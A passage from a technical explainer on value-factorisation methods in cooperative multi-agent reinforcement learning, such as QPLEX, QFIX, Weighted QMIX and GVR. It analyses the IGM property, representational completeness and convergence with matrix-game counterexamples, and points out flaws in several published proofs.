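|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 8 | 0 | any positive number | 8 |
| Exactly one A | −12 | −1 | 20 | −12 |
| No A | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |

If agent 2 plays B and agent 1 switches from A to B, agent 1's advantage falls from 0 to −1, but the joint value rises from −12 to 0. This cannot happen with a monotone function of these utilities. It is possible here because the weight also drops from 20 to 4.

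The formula also covers the utilities that QTRAN's condition excluded, which were 10 for A and 0 for B and C. The advantages of B and C are then −10, so w is 2 when exactly one agent plays A and 0.4 when neither does. Rescaling the utilities only rescales the weights.

The film game has no exact solution because (B, B) would need a weight of zero, but the close approximation that values (B, B) at 0.99 has one. If B has an advantage of −1 for both agents and b is 1, the weight is 0.005 for (B, B) and 1 for the mismatched pairs.

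This kind of calculation also reveals an error in the proof that QPLEX is complete. To show that suitable weights exist, Wang and colleagues divide the joint advantage equally among all N agents and choose each λ_i to produce agent i's share. But an agent that acts greedily has an advantage of zero, so no weight can make it contribute its share. At (A, B) in the penalty game, the joint advantage is −20 and each agent's share is −10. Agent 2 contributes −10 and agent 1 contributes nothing, so the formula gives 8 − 10 = −2 instead of −12. Baisero and colleagues repeat these weights when they discuss the proof. Dividing the joint advantage only among the agents that act non-greedily corrects the error, so QPLEX's completeness result stands. In this example, agent 2's weight becomes 20.

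### QFIX

The formula leads directly to a family of methods. QFIX takes an existing model that satisfies IGM, such as VDN or QMIX, and uses its joint advantage as f:

Q(h, a) = w(h, a) Adv_base(h, a) + b(h)

Here Adv_base is the base model's joint advantage. Two additional networks compute w and b. For VDN, the joint advantage is the sum of the agents' advantages:

Q(h, a) = w(h, a) (u_1 + ... + u_N) + b(h)

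For QMIX, the advantage is the mixing function's output for the chosen actions minus its output for the greedy ones. In both cases, the base model determines which joint actions are best, and w and b correct the values.

Baisero and colleagues also tested a variant with a separate weight for each agent, which resembles QPLEX without its first round of rescaling. Separate weights do not enlarge the class of functions, since one weight per joint action is already enough, but they may affect how easily the model learns. In StarCraft battles between teams of 20, QPLEX's mixing networks had up to 882,000 parameters, compared with 138,000 for the version of QFIX built on VDN and 743,000 for the version built on QMIX. Most of the saving therefore depends on using a simple base model.

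The proof requires the base model to satisfy the set version of IGM. VDN always does, but a monotone function with flat stretches may not. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore states a weaker form of the property for QMIX, which requires only that the combinations of greedy actions be a subset of the best joint actions.

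In the earlier example, the joint value was the smaller of two utilities, and (A, A) and (B, A) tied for best even though only A was greedy for agent 1. Both joint actions have a base advantage of zero, so QFIX gives both the value b(h), whatever w is. With these utilities, QFIX therefore cannot represent a game in which (A, A) has a higher value than (B, A).

A strictly increasing mixing function removes this problem. QMIX's network is strictly increasing unless every path from some agent's utility to the output has a weight of zero. A weight of exactly zero is unlikely after training, but QFIX needs a very large w to correct a joint advantage that is very close to zero.

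### The additive variant

Baisero and colleagues ran their experiments with a rearranged version called Q+FIX:

Q(h, a) = Q_base(h, a) + w(h, a) Adv_base(h, a) + b(h)

The base value Q_base is the sum of the base model's highest value and its joint advantage. The total weight on the joint advantage is therefore 1 + w, and w only has to be greater than −1. In the penalty game, with the same utilities as before, the weights become 19 and 3 instead of 20 and 4. If w and b are both zero, Q+FIX is identical to the base model, so the additional networks only have to learn corrections.

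The two versions can represent the same functions when w and b can depend on the joint history, but they learn differently. In QFIX built on VDN, an update at a greedy joint action changes only b, because each advantage is the greedy action's utility minus itself, which is always zero. In Q+FIX, the same update also changes the utilities, because their sum is still part of the joint value. This may be one reason for the large practical gains that Baisero and colleagues report for Q+FIX.

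They also adopt a technique from QPLEX, which treats the advantages in the additional term as fixed numbers when computing corrections to the utilities. Suppose agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays B in the penalty game, where w is 19. The joint value contains agent 2's utility for B once in the sum and 19 times in the additional term, which also subtracts its utility for A 19 times. Without the technique, a correction that raises the joint value raises agent 2's utility for B with a factor of 20 and lowers its utility for A with a factor of 19. With the technique, only the utility for B changes, with a factor of 1.

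The utilities then receive equal corrections for all chosen actions, as in VDN, although the error comes from the full joint value. Wang and colleagues justified the technique as a way to stabilise training. Baisero and colleagues say that nobody fully understands why it helps, and suggest that it stops very large or small weights from distorting the corrections.

For some tasks, the loss also penalised the square of the additional terms, w × Adv_base + b, early in training, and this penalty was gradually removed. The model therefore starts close to its base model, which gives the utilities time to learn before the corrections become large. In the penalty game, however, this means starting near VDN, whose best fit under uniform data ranks A last.

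### What the networks can approximate

In the algebra above, w can be any positive function, but a neural network has to approximate it. Wang and colleagues based their completeness claim on a universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough network can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function. Baisero and colleagues point out that the weight functions in the proof need not be continuous, even if the utilities and joint values are.

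For example, suppose every agent observes a number x between −1 and 1. When agent 1 plays B and everyone else acts greedily, the joint advantage is −|x| and agent 1's own advantage is −x². Both are zero at x = 0 and negative elsewhere, as IGM requires. But the formula requires w = |x|/x² = 1/|x|, which grows without limit as x approaches zero, so no continuous function on the whole interval matches it.

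Baisero and colleagues therefore use a weaker theorem and restrict the completeness claim for QPLEX and QFIX to measurable functions. Measurability is a mild condition from probability theory that holds for every continuous function and for functions built from continuous pieces in any ordinary way. For measurable functions, a large enough network can be accurate except on a set of inputs whose probability can be made as small as desired.

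In the example, capping w at 100 gives the wrong value of w whenever x is within 0.01 of zero. But the error in the joint value never exceeds 0.0025, because the advantage that w multiplies is tiny there. IGM still holds exactly, since the capped weight is positive. If a task has finitely many joint histories and actions, every function on them is measurable, so the restriction excludes none of them.

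Network size is a more practical limit. In the matrix games, Wang and colleagues used two or three layers to compute the weights, and larger networks converged faster. In StarCraft they used a single layer with four heads, because more complex networks were harder to train. The theorem assumes the networks can be as large as necessary, so it does not show that this small network can represent every function with the property.

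### When the mixing function receives the true state

The theory behind QMIX and QPLEX describes joint values that depend on the joint history, but most implementations give the mixing function the true state s instead. The model then computes Q(h, s, a), whose best joint action might change with s even when no agent can see the difference. Marchesini and colleagues adapted the definition of IGM by averaging over the possible states:

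argmax_a Σ_s P(s | h) Q(h, s, a) = argmax_a1 Q_1(h_1, a_1) × ... × argmax_aN Q_N(h_N, a_N)

Here P(s | h) is the probability of state s given the joint history. This history-state version of IGM requires the joint action that is best given everything the agents have collectively seen, rather than the one that is best when the state is also known.

The difference matters in the QTRAN++ game with two hidden states, where (A, A) is best on average but (B, B) is best in the second state. Utilities that rank A first satisfy the history-state version in this game.

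Marchesini and colleagues prove that QMIX and QPLEX satisfy their definition. In both methods, the state can change the weights but not their sign, so the agents' greedy joint action has the highest value in every state. A joint action that is best in every state is also best on average, whatever the states' probabilities. For QMIX, the set version again requires a strictly increasing mixing function.

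The proof relies on a stronger property than the definition requires, which limits what the models can represent. The true joint value of the game with two hidden states satisfies the history-state version, but the best joint action differs between the states. QMIX, QPLEX and QFIX cannot represent this value, even if their weights depend on both the joint history and the state. Baisero and colleagues wrote that they did not believe QFIX could represent every function that satisfies the history-state version, and this game shows that it cannot.

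A weaker result does hold. If w and b depend on both the joint history and the state, QFIX's joint values, averaged over the states, can represent every function with the original property. The proof uses weights that do not vary with the state.

Marchesini and colleagues conclude that the state introduces no additional bias into QMIX or QPLEX. Their proof supports this as far as agreement between the utilities and the joint value is concerned, but the state can still affect which utilities training finds. Suppose only agent 1's action, A or B, affects the reward, and no agent sees the state. In one state, which occurs three quarters of the time, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0. In the other, A gives 0 and B gives 2. The average reward is 0.75 for A and 0.5 for B, so a complete model without the state would fit these averages and choose A.

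A model that receives the state is trained to fit the payoffs in each state separately, but it must rank the actions the same way in both. If it ranks A first, its closest fit in the second state values both actions at about 1. The squared errors there add up to 2, or 0.5 after weighting by the state's probability of 1/4. If it ranks B first, its closest fit in the first state values both actions at about 0.5. The squared errors there add up to 0.5, or 0.375 after weighting by 3/4. With equal data on both actions, the closest fit overall therefore ranks B first, and the team earns 0.5 instead of 0.75. The utilities and the joint value agree, but the model has learned the worse action because it received the state.

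The state may also be less useful than its widespread use suggests. Marchesini and colleagues found that, on one StarCraft-style map, a tuned QPLEX got more reward on average when they replaced the state with zeros.

### Weights that see only the state

QPLEX's usual implementation computes its weights and constants from the state alone. Marchesini and colleagues show that this version still satisfies IGM but argue that it is no longer complete. Part of their argument is that its advantage term can express only monotone functions. QPLEX can express more than that, because λ_i still depends on the joint action. In the penalty game, which has only one state, QPLEX can use the same weights as before and represent every payoff.

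Completeness fails for a different reason, when the joint history contains information that the state does not record. Suppose each agent again sees one of two coins before the penalty game, but someone then removes the coins, so the state does not depend on what they showed. Let the joint value of (A, A) be 18 if the coins matched and 8 if they did not, with every other joint action worth less. Utilities that rank A first satisfy IGM for this joint value.

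At the greedy joint action, QPLEX's advantage term is zero, so its joint value is the sum of one term per agent and a constant. With state-only weights, each agent's term depends only on the coin that agent saw. No such sum can produce these values, which is why QTRAN needed its correction V. With weights and constants that depend on the joint history, QPLEX can add 10 when the coins matched.

Such joint values can arise in training even if the coins have no effect on the rewards. If each agent's current policy is to choose a film later based on its own coin, the pair will choose the same film only if the coins matched, so the policy's expected reward depends on both coins even though the state includes neither.

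DuelMIX, which Marchesini and colleagues propose, addresses only part of the problem. It learns each agent's best value and advantages separately, and combines the best values with weights that depend on both the joint history and the state. This lets it represent the values of 18 and 8. But the weights on its advantages still depend only on the state and the joint action.

Suppose (B, B) falls short of (A, A) by 10 if the coins matched and by 1 if they did not. In DuelMIX, the shortfall is again the sum of two terms, each depending on one agent's coin, so the shortfalls for the two matching outcomes must add up to the same total as those for the two mismatched outcomes. Here the totals are 20 and 2, so DuelMIX cannot represent this joint value, although Marchesini and colleagues claim it is complete. Their proof uses advantage weights that vary with the agents' histories, which the architecture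 does not allow.

QFIX with state-only weights is even more restricted, because its value for a greedy joint action is b(s), which cannot depend on either coin. Q+FIX adds the base model's value, so it can represent effects of each agent's own history. Baisero and colleagues treat the two versions as having the same properties when the weights depend on the state. With state-only weights, however, Q+FIX can represent joint values that QFIX cannot, though neither version is complete.

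The consistency proof for QMIX and QPLEX does not carry over to Weighted QMIX, because Weighted QMIX also trains a joint value function without the monotonicity restriction, and the best joint action under that function can change with the state. The original analysis of Weighted QMIX avoids this problem by assuming that every agent sees the full state. Marchesini and colleagues know of no extension to partial observation.

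In their StarCraft tests, Baisero and colleagues gave Q+FIX state-only weights to match the available implementation of QPLEX, so neither method could represent every function with the property.

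## Does satisfying the property lead agents to the truly best joint action?

IGM makes the agents' choices agree with the learned joint value, but the learned value may be wrong. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Greedy-based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a second condition, True-Global-Max (TGM). It holds when the joint action with the highest learned value also has the highest true value:

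argmax_a Q(h, a) = argmax_a Q_true(s, a)

Here Q_true(s, a) is the team's true expected future reward from joint action a in state s. Wan and colleagues do not consider ties. If IGM and TGM both hold, the agents' separate choices form the truly best joint action.

VDN always satisfies IGM, but it fails TGM in the penalty game, where it learned the highest value for (C, B). QTRAN can satisfy TGM but fail IGM, because its joint value can match every payoff while its utilities are still highest for the wrong action.

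### How the data decide the outcome

The earlier calculation for VDN assumed that every joint action appears equally often in the data. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived the best additive fit for data where these frequencies differ, provided that the agents choose independently, try every action, and can each infer the state from what they observe. An action's fitted utility is then its average target over the teammates' actions in the data, plus a constant shared by all of that agent's actions.

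In the penalty game, these averages are the same as those calculated earlier for an independent learner. If agent 2 plays A with probability p, agent 1's fitted utility is 20p − 12 for A and −12p for B and C, up to a shared constant, so A again scores higher only if p is greater than 3/8. VDN trains the agents together, but relative overgeneralisation still affects it because each agent has a single score for A, which mixes the payoffs of 8 and −12 in the proportions in which they occur in the data.

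Under epsilon-greedy exploration, p is ε/3 if the team already prefers B, as before, and 1 − 2ε/3 if it already prefers A.

| Epsilon | p if the team prefers (B, B) | p if the team prefers (A, A) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The middle column never reaches 0.375, so a team at (B, B) never learns to prefer A, however much it explores. A team at (A, A), the best joint action, stays there as long as epsilon is below 0.9375, but leaves if it explores more than that.

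The usual training schedule makes this worse. Epsilon often starts at 1, when the data favour B and C, and then falls. By the time epsilon is low enough for (A, A) to be stable, the team already prefers another joint action.

More exploration does help in some games. If the penalty were −4 instead of −12, A would be the better choice whenever p exceeded 0.25. A team at (B, B) would then switch to A once epsilon rose above 0.75, and a team at (A, A) would stay there at any epsilon.

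### Stable points

Wan and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general method. They expressed the fitted joint value in terms of the true values, epsilon and the team's current greedy joint action. The current greedy joint action determines the data, and fitting to those data produces a new greedy joint action. If the two match, training can settle on that action. To guarantee TGM, the best joint action has to be the only such stable point.

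They tested the formula on a version of the penalty game in which (C, C) pays 6 instead of 0. With epsilon at 0.2, VDN can settle on either (A, A) or (C, C), and what it learns depends on which:

| Joint action | Payoff | Learned value if the team settles on (A, A) | Learned value if the team settles on (C, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 8 | 7.38 | −24.34 |
| (C, C) | 6 | −23.19 | 5.75 |

In both cases the estimated value of the joint action the team plays is nearly right, but the estimate for the alternative is off by about 30. The team tries the alternative so rarely that this error hardly affects the fit.

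In this game, the worse joint action, (C, C), is stable at every epsilon, but the better one, (A, A), is stable only below 0.857. At an epsilon of 0.4, about 35% of training runs ended at (A, A) and 65% at (C, C).

Wan and colleagues claim that the same formula holds for monotone functions, but their derivation assumes that the joint value is a weighted sum of the utilities plus a constant. QMIX's hidden layer lets it represent more than that, and Son and colleagues found that VDN and QMIX learned clearly different values from the same data in the penalty game. The formula therefore covers methods such as Qatten, but not QMIX in general.

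### Changing the targets

Their remedy, greedy-based value representation (GVR), keeps the restricted function but trains it on different targets. If a joint action is no better than the current greedy one, GVR replaces its target with a number slightly below the learned value of the greedy joint action:

new target = Q(h, ā) − α |Q(h, ā)|

Here ā is the greedy joint action and α is a positive setting. The greedy joint action and any better ones keep their true targets. The model does not learn how bad the worse joint actions are, since this does not matter for finding the best one.

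Suppose a team prefers (C, C) in the modified game, has learned a value of 5.8 for it, and uses an α of 0.1. The new targets are 8 for (A, A), 6 for (C, C) and 5.22 for everything else. The −12 payoffs no longer appear in the targets, so A scores badly only because agents rarely play it together. With these targets, the team leaves (C, C) once epsilon exceeds about 0.54, whereas with the original targets it never leaves. Once the best joint action is greedy, it stays greedy at any epsilon because every other target is lower.

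The exploration needed to escape a suboptimal joint action grows with the size of the team. If four agents must all change their actions at once, and each picks the required action with probability ε/3, the probability that they all do is (ε/3)^4. In a four-agent game where the better joint action was worth 30% more, Wan and colleagues calculated that ε had to exceed 0.837, and their experimental results matched this calculation. Giving better joint actions more weight in the loss could also allow escape, but in one four-agent example the required weight was about 660, which makes training unstable.

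GVR therefore stores episodes that contain better joint actions in a separate memory and replays them throughout training. Their share of the training data no longer depends on how often the team finds them by chance, but the team still has to find them at least once.

To recognise a better joint action, GVR trains several networks to predict the return of the greedy policy. It counts an action as better if the return that followed was more than three standard deviations above the networks' average prediction. This standard deviation measures how much the networks' predictions differ, not how much returns vary by chance. If rewards are random, the networks may predict nearly the same average return, so a lucky episode can pass the test even though its actions were no better.

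In matrix games with 9, 216 and 20,736 joint actions, GVR was the only method tested whose median run found the best joint action in all three. QTRAN and QPLEX were also tested, and their errors did not fall during training in the two larger games.

### Giving good joint actions more weight

*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) keeps the true targets but changes how much each joint action counts in the fit. The paper first describes an idealised QMIX that repeatedly computes a target for every joint action, then replaces the targets with the closest monotone function. In this version, every agent sees the full state, every joint action counts equally, and the algorithm always finds the closest fit, which rules out exploration and optimisation as causes of failure.

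The second step can still fail. In the film game, two monotone functions fit equally well. Each gives one matching pair its correct value of 1 and the other three joint actions a value of 1/3.

Rashid and colleagues also use the penalty game to argue that the closest fit can rank the wrong joint action highest. The fit they print gives −12 to all five joint actions that include A, and 0 to the rest. It is not the closest fit, because its total squared error is 400. The fit described earlier, with 8 for (A, A) and −6 for everything else, has an error of 288, and no monotone function does better. Their argument would work if the reward for (A, A) were slightly smaller. With a reward of 6, the closest fit would rank A last, with an error of 259 compared with 288 for ranking it first.

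Weighted QMIX minimises a weighted error instead:

Σ_a w(s, a) [ Q(s, a) − q(s, a) ]²

Rashid and colleagues propose two ways to weight joint actions when fitting a monotone function to the target values. Central weighting gives the best joint action a weight of 1 and all others a smaller weight α. Optimistic weighting gives a weight of 1 to every joint action whose target value is higher than its fitted value, and α to the rest. Optimistic weighting does not require knowing the best joint action in advance.

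In the version where (A, A) gives a reward of 6, central weighting with α = 0.5 halves the error of ranking A first, from 288 to 144, because all of that error comes from other joint actions. The error of ranking A last falls only from 259 to 216, because much of it comes from (A, A) itself. The closest fit now ranks A first.

How small α must be depends on the game. If the reward for (A, A) is 6, any α below 0.875 works. If it is 1, α must be below about 0.09. In the predator-prey tests by Wan and colleagues, Weighted QMIX with an α of 0.1 succeeded when the penalty for a lone capture was −2 but failed with larger penalties.

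### A gap in the guarantee

Rashid and colleagues state that, for either set of weights, some positive α gives the fit the same best joint action as the targets, whatever the targets are. The following game is a counterexample:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 8 | −12 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 7 | 0 |

Agent 2 should always play A. Agent 1 does slightly better with A if agent 2 plays A, but much better with B if agent 2 plays B. A monotone function has to rank agent 1's actions the same way in both cases.

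Under central weighting, a fit that ranks A first for agent 1 sets both values in the second column to −6, which adds 72α to the weighted error. A fit that ranks B first only has to replace 8 and 7 with a single value, which adds less than α. The closest fit therefore ranks B first however small α is, so the team plays (B, A) and earns 7. Optimistic weighting leads to the same choice.

In this fit, (A, A) and (B, A) tie for the highest value. The theorem is therefore correct in the weaker sense that, with a small enough α, the best joint action is always among those with the highest fitted value. But the agents act on their utilities, and agent 1's utility must be higher for B than for A to produce the values in the second column.

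The guarantee also assumes that every agent sees the full state. An agent that cannot tell two states apart ranks its actions the same way in both, whatever the weights.

### Weighted QMIX with neural networks

The practical version trains a second joint value, Q̂, without the monotonicity restriction. This is necessary because a fit that gives most joint actions little weight is often inaccurate about their values. The monotone function proposes the next joint action and Q̂ evaluates it:

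target = r + γ Q̂(h′, ā′)

Rashid and colleagues prove that in the idealised setting Q̂ converges to the true optimal values. The proof relies on the theorem about the weights, so it has the same gap. If the two-agent game above were the second step of a longer task, the target for the first step would use 7 instead of 8.

Optimistic weighting has another problem when rewards are random. The theory applies the weights to expected values, but the algorithm applies them to individual targets, so it gives lucky outcomes more weight than unlucky ones. With an α of 0.1, an action that yields 10 or −10 with equal probability gets a fitted value of about 8.2, although its average reward is 0. An agent would choose it over an action with a guaranteed reward of 5.

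In a predator-prey task with eight agents and a penalty of −2 for lone captures, both versions of Weighted QMIX learned to catch prey, and did so faster than QTRAN. QMIX and QPLEX failed, even though QPLEX can represent the required values.

The weights also made training less sensitive to exploration. In a StarCraft battle with 24 agents, Rashid and colleagues lowered epsilon over either 50,000 or one million steps. Weighted QMIX learned to win with both schedules, but QMIX failed with the longer one. More exploration adds poor joint actions to QMIX's data, and fitting them makes its estimates for good joint actions less accurate. On the corridor map, Weighted QMIX did worse than QMIX. Changing the design of the extra network, Q̂, improved Weighted QMIX's results considerably, so that network was at least part of the cause.

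### When the fit is repeated

In a task with several steps, each fit supplies the targets for the next one, so an error can grow from round to round. Wang and colleagues studied this with fitted Q-iteration, which computes a target for each recorded step, finds the function in the allowed class that best fits the targets, and repeats with the new function.

They give an example with two agents and two states in which an additive function diverges. In state 1, every reward is 0 and the world never leaves the state. State 2 works as follows:

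| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | reward 1, stay | reward 0, stay |
| **Agent 1: B** | reward 0, stay | reward 0, move to state 1 |

The agents should play (A, A) forever, which is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. Let V be the current estimate of the value of state 2, and take the value of state 1 as 0, which it approaches from any starting point. The targets are 1 + γV for (A, A), γV for the two mixed joint actions, and 0 for (B, B). With uniform data, the additive fit gives (A, A) a value of

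2 × (1 + 2γV)/2 − (1 + 3γV)/4 = 0.75 + 1.25γV

This becomes the next V. If γ is greater than 0.8, each round multiplies V by more than 1, so V grows without limit. If γ is 0.9 and V starts at 0, it passes the correct value of 10 in the ninth round and reaches about 2,160 after 50 rounds.

The cause is the low target for (B, B). When one agent switches from B to A while the other plays B, the team avoids state 1 and gains γV. An additive function must give the same credit for that switch when the other agent plays A, even though the true gain is then only 1. Once γV exceeds 1, the fit overestimates (A, A), which raises the next round's targets.

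The agents still choose correctly in state 2, because A keeps the higher utility throughout, but the inflated estimate distorts their choices in earlier states. If they could either enter state 2 or take a guaranteed reward of 20, the estimate would eventually lead them to enter state 2.

Collecting new data with the current policy in every round can prevent this. If both agents prefer A and explore with probability epsilon, the update becomes

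V ← γ(1 + ε²/4)V + 1 − ε²/4

For γ = 0.9, the results are:

| Epsilon | Value that V approaches | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 10 |
| 1.0 | none, V grows without limit | 10 |

Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if the optimal policy is unique and epsilon is small enough, an additive function has at least one stable solution whose greedy actions are optimal. However, training may not reach that solution. The penalty game has such a solution at (A, A), but a team that starts at (B, B) stays there.

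### Convergence with an IGM-complete class

Wang and colleagues also prove that fitted Q-iteration converges to the optimal joint value from any starting point if it uses the full class of functions with the IGM property. The proof needs these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states, and each agent can identify the current one from its latest observation.
- The data include every joint action at every joint observation, with enough samples to make the average targets exact.
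- Each round finds the best fit in the whole class.

Under these assumptions, the class can fit each round's targets exactly, so each round is the same as ordinary Q-learning with a complete table and multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 10 falls to at most about 0.05 after 50 rounds. Unlike the additive result, this one does not depend on how often each joint action appears, as long as none is missing.

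The proof can fail when joint actions tie for best. Under the set version of IGM, the class can come arbitrarily close to the film game's payoffs but contains no closest fit, so the third assumption fails. The proof works for this game if IGM requires only that the agents choose one of the best joint actions.

The first assumption excludes the coin game and most other problems with partial observation. It makes the task equivalent to one that a single controller could solve, with the agents differing only in how they perceive the same state. Wang and colleagues chose this setting because the general problem is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited.

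The third assumption is hard to meet in practice. QPLEX can represent the whole class in principle, yet it failed in the predator-prey task of Rashid and colleagues and in the larger matrix games of Wan and colleagues. A network that can represent the right values may still not learn them in a limited number of training steps.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on nine StarCraft maps, using fixed data recorded while a VDN team was learning. They added the full state to each agent's observations so that the first assumption would hold. QPLEX and QTRAN performed best, and VDN performed poorly even though the data came from another VDN team. This fits the theory, which predicts that additive functions are more sensitive to data from other policies.

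### Games in which a sum stays exact

An additive function is safe if every round's targets are themselves sums. This is the case if the reward is a sum of terms that each depend on the state and one agent's action, and the transition probabilities split in the same way. For example, the environment might pick one agent at random at each step and let only that agent's action affect the next state. The target then has the form

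Σ_i [ r_i(s, a_i) + γ Σ_s′ F_i(s′ | s, a_i) V(s′) ]

where r_i is agent i's part of the reward and F_i is its part of the transition probability. Whatever V is, this is a sum of one term per agent, so the fit has no error to pass on.

*Understanding Value Decomposition Algorithms in Deep Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dou, Kuba and Yang, 2022) calls games that split in this way decomposable, and proves that fitted Q-iteration leads to the optimal joint value in such games. The two-state example is not decomposable, because the world leaves state 2 only if both agents play B.

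### Errors caused by missing information

When agents see only part of the state, even an IGM-complete class may be unable to fit the targets. Hong and colleagues, who argue that such errors accumulate through the learning target, divide the error at each step into a part e_split, caused by replacing the state with local observations, and a part e_other, which includes noise and the limits of the network. Since each target contains the next step's estimate, the total error at time t is

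Σ_k γ^k [ e_split(t + k) + e_other(t + k) ]

where k counts the remaining steps. If e_split were 0.1 at every step and γ were 0.99, its contribution could approach 10 in a long task. This is close to a worst case, because errors with opposite signs partly cancel.

The proposed remedy, IGM-DA, keeps the split out of the learning targets. It first uses a method such as QMIX to train expert agents whose utilities receive the full state. Learner agents, which receive only local observations, then imitate the experts. As a result, e_split appears only once in the formula, at the current step.

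The learners imitate the experts using an existing method called DAgger. The learners act, and the experts label each situation the learners reach with the action they would have taken. The experts also keep training on this data, so they adapt to the situations that the learners' mistakes create. Copying recorded expert behaviour instead worked much less well on the hardest map tested.

Hong and colleagues tested the method in StarCraft, again with a sight range of 0. The average win rates over six maps were:

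| Base method | Without imitation | With imitation |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 47.8% | 68.9% |
| QPLEX | 41.0% | 63.1% |
| DMIX, which learns the distribution of returns | 50.4% | 67.0% |

The gains varied widely between maps. QMIX's win rate rose from 1.9% to 43.9% on one map, but only from 98.3% to 99.2% on another. The gains were also smaller when the agents could see further.

These results show that the method helps, but they don't show that accumulated error was the reason. The experts also have an easier learning problem because they see the whole state from the start, and this alone could produce better behaviour to imitate.

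Imitation can also lead to the wrong policy. Hong and colleagues show that when a learner cannot tell certain situations apart, its best score for an action is the share of those situations in which the expert takes that action. The learner therefore follows the expert's most common choice, regardless of how much each choice is worth. In the coin game with a safe option worth 0.9, experts who see the coin always match it and earn 1. A learner that cannot see the coin never observes an expert choosing "safe", so it picks heads or tails. The team then earns 1/2 on average, although choosing "safe" would have earned it 0.9.

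## Can agents learn consistent choices without a built-in constraint?

VDN, QMIX and QPLEX build IGM into the joint value, and QTRAN penalises violations of it. A simpler option is to train an unrestricted mixing function and see whether the agents' utilities end up ranking the right actions first. *Beyond Monotonicity* does this by letting QMIX's mixing weights take either sign. It claims that ordinary exploration then leads the agents to learn utilities that satisfy IGM. The proof of this claim fails, so only the experiments support the method.

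### A perfect fit with the wrong choices

The paper's first example, Game A, is the penalty game with a reward of 12 instead of 8 for (A, A). Leave out action C, which has the same payoffs as B, and suppose that each agent has a utility of 0 for A and 1 for B. An unrestricted mixing function can then be

f(q_1, q_2) = 12 − 24q_1 − 24q_2 + 36q_1q_2

This function gives 12 for (A, A), −12 for the two mismatched pairs and 0 for (B, B), so every payoff is correct. But both agents rank B first, so they play (B, B) and earn 0. QMIX rules out this function because, when agent 2 plays A, the joint value falls from 12 to −12 as agent 1's utility rises from 0 to 1.

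An unrestricted mixing function can use the utilities only as labels. If each of an agent's actions has a different utility, the utility identifies the action, so the function can return the right payoff however the utilities rank the actions. For example, with utilities of 1 for A and 0 for B, −12q_1 − 12q_2 + 36q_1q_2 fits the same payoffs perfectly, and the agents choose (A, A).

*Beyond Monotonicity* argues that when agents always act at random, infinitely many solutions fit the payoffs perfectly. Some of these solutions violate IGM, and nothing in the loss favours the ones that satisfy it.

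### Does near-greedy exploration rule out the wrong solutions?

When agents act nearly greedily, their utilities also determine which joint actions appear in the data. *Beyond Monotonicity* argues that this feedback makes the wrong solutions unstable. To analyse it, the paper replaces epsilon-greedy exploration with a smooth rule, under which an agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q_i/τ). A small τ makes the agent nearly greedy. The loss is

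L = Σ_a μ(a) [y(a) − Q(a)]²

where μ(a) is the probability that the agents play joint action a, and y(a) is its payoff. Training moves the utilities downhill on this loss.

According to the paper's instability theorem, the loss curves downwards in at least one direction from a perfect fit that violates IGM, as it does at the middle of a saddle, so a small disturbance sends training away from that fit. According to a companion theorem, perfect fits that satisfy IGM are stable.

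The instability theorem is false. The loss is a sum of squares with non-negative weights, so it can never be below zero, and at a perfect fit it is exactly zero. No direction from there leads downhill. If the functions are smooth, the curvature in any direction is

2 Σ_a μ(a) × (slope of Q(a) in that direction)²

which cannot be negative. Changes in μ do not contribute, because they multiply errors that are zero at a perfect fit.

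In the example with the wrong ranking, training instead restores the wrong solution after a disturbance. If agent 1's utility for A rises from 0 to 0.1 while the mixing function stays the same, the value of (A, A) falls to 9.6 and that of (A, B) rises to −10.8. Correcting either error pushes the utility back down towards 0. More exploration would not help, because at a perfect fit every joint action the agents could try already has the right value.

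A calculation in the paper's appendix conflicts with the instability theorem. The proof that solutions satisfying IGM are stable shows that the curvature is twice a squared slope. This derivation never uses the assumption that the solution satisfies IGM, so it also gives non-negative curvature for solutions that violate IGM.

For those solutions, however, the paper gives a different formula:

curvature ≈ −(C/τ) [y(g′) − y(g)]

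Here g is the agents' current greedy joint action, g′ is the joint action after one agent switches to its action in the best joint action, and C is a positive constant. The proof then assumes that the switch raises the payoff, because g is not the best joint action. This assumption also fails in Game A, where agents who both play B can only gain if both switch. If just one switches to A, the payoff falls from 0 to −12, and the formula gives a positive curvature of 12C/τ.

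The paper first appeared in November 2025. The version in the AAAI conference proceedings, published in March 2026, repeats the theorem and its proof sketch without a correction.

Training may still end at a correct solution. The theorem concerns points where the loss is already zero, and training starts elsewhere. Which zero-loss solution it reaches may depend on the initial weights and on the data the agents collect during training.

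### What the method learns in two games

*Beyond Monotonicity* trained its unconstrained version of QMIX on two one-step games with epsilon-greedy exploration. In Game A, it learned the whole table:

| Joint action | Payoff | Unconstrained | QMIX | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 12 | 12.0 | −12.0 | 12.0 |
| Exactly one A | −12 | −12.0 | −12.0 | −17.8 to −14.6 |
| No A | 0 | 0.0 | −0.1 to 0.0 | −44.9 to −44.0 |
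| Agents' choice | | (A, A) | B or C | (A, A) |

Game B gives a reward of 12 for (A, A), 10 whenever at least one agent plays C, and 0 otherwise. QMIX chose (C, C) and received 10. The unconstrained method again learned every payoff and chose (A, A), and so did QTRAN in both games.

In Game B, QPLEX learned a value of −789.9 for (C, C), where the reward is 10, and 6.9 for (A, B), where the reward is 0. A team already playing (A, A) rarely tries the other joint actions, so errors in their values add little to the loss. This is a likelier explanation than the paper's, which attributes the failure to QPLEX's constraints, because QPLEX can represent both tables and learned the original penalty game accurately from random play.

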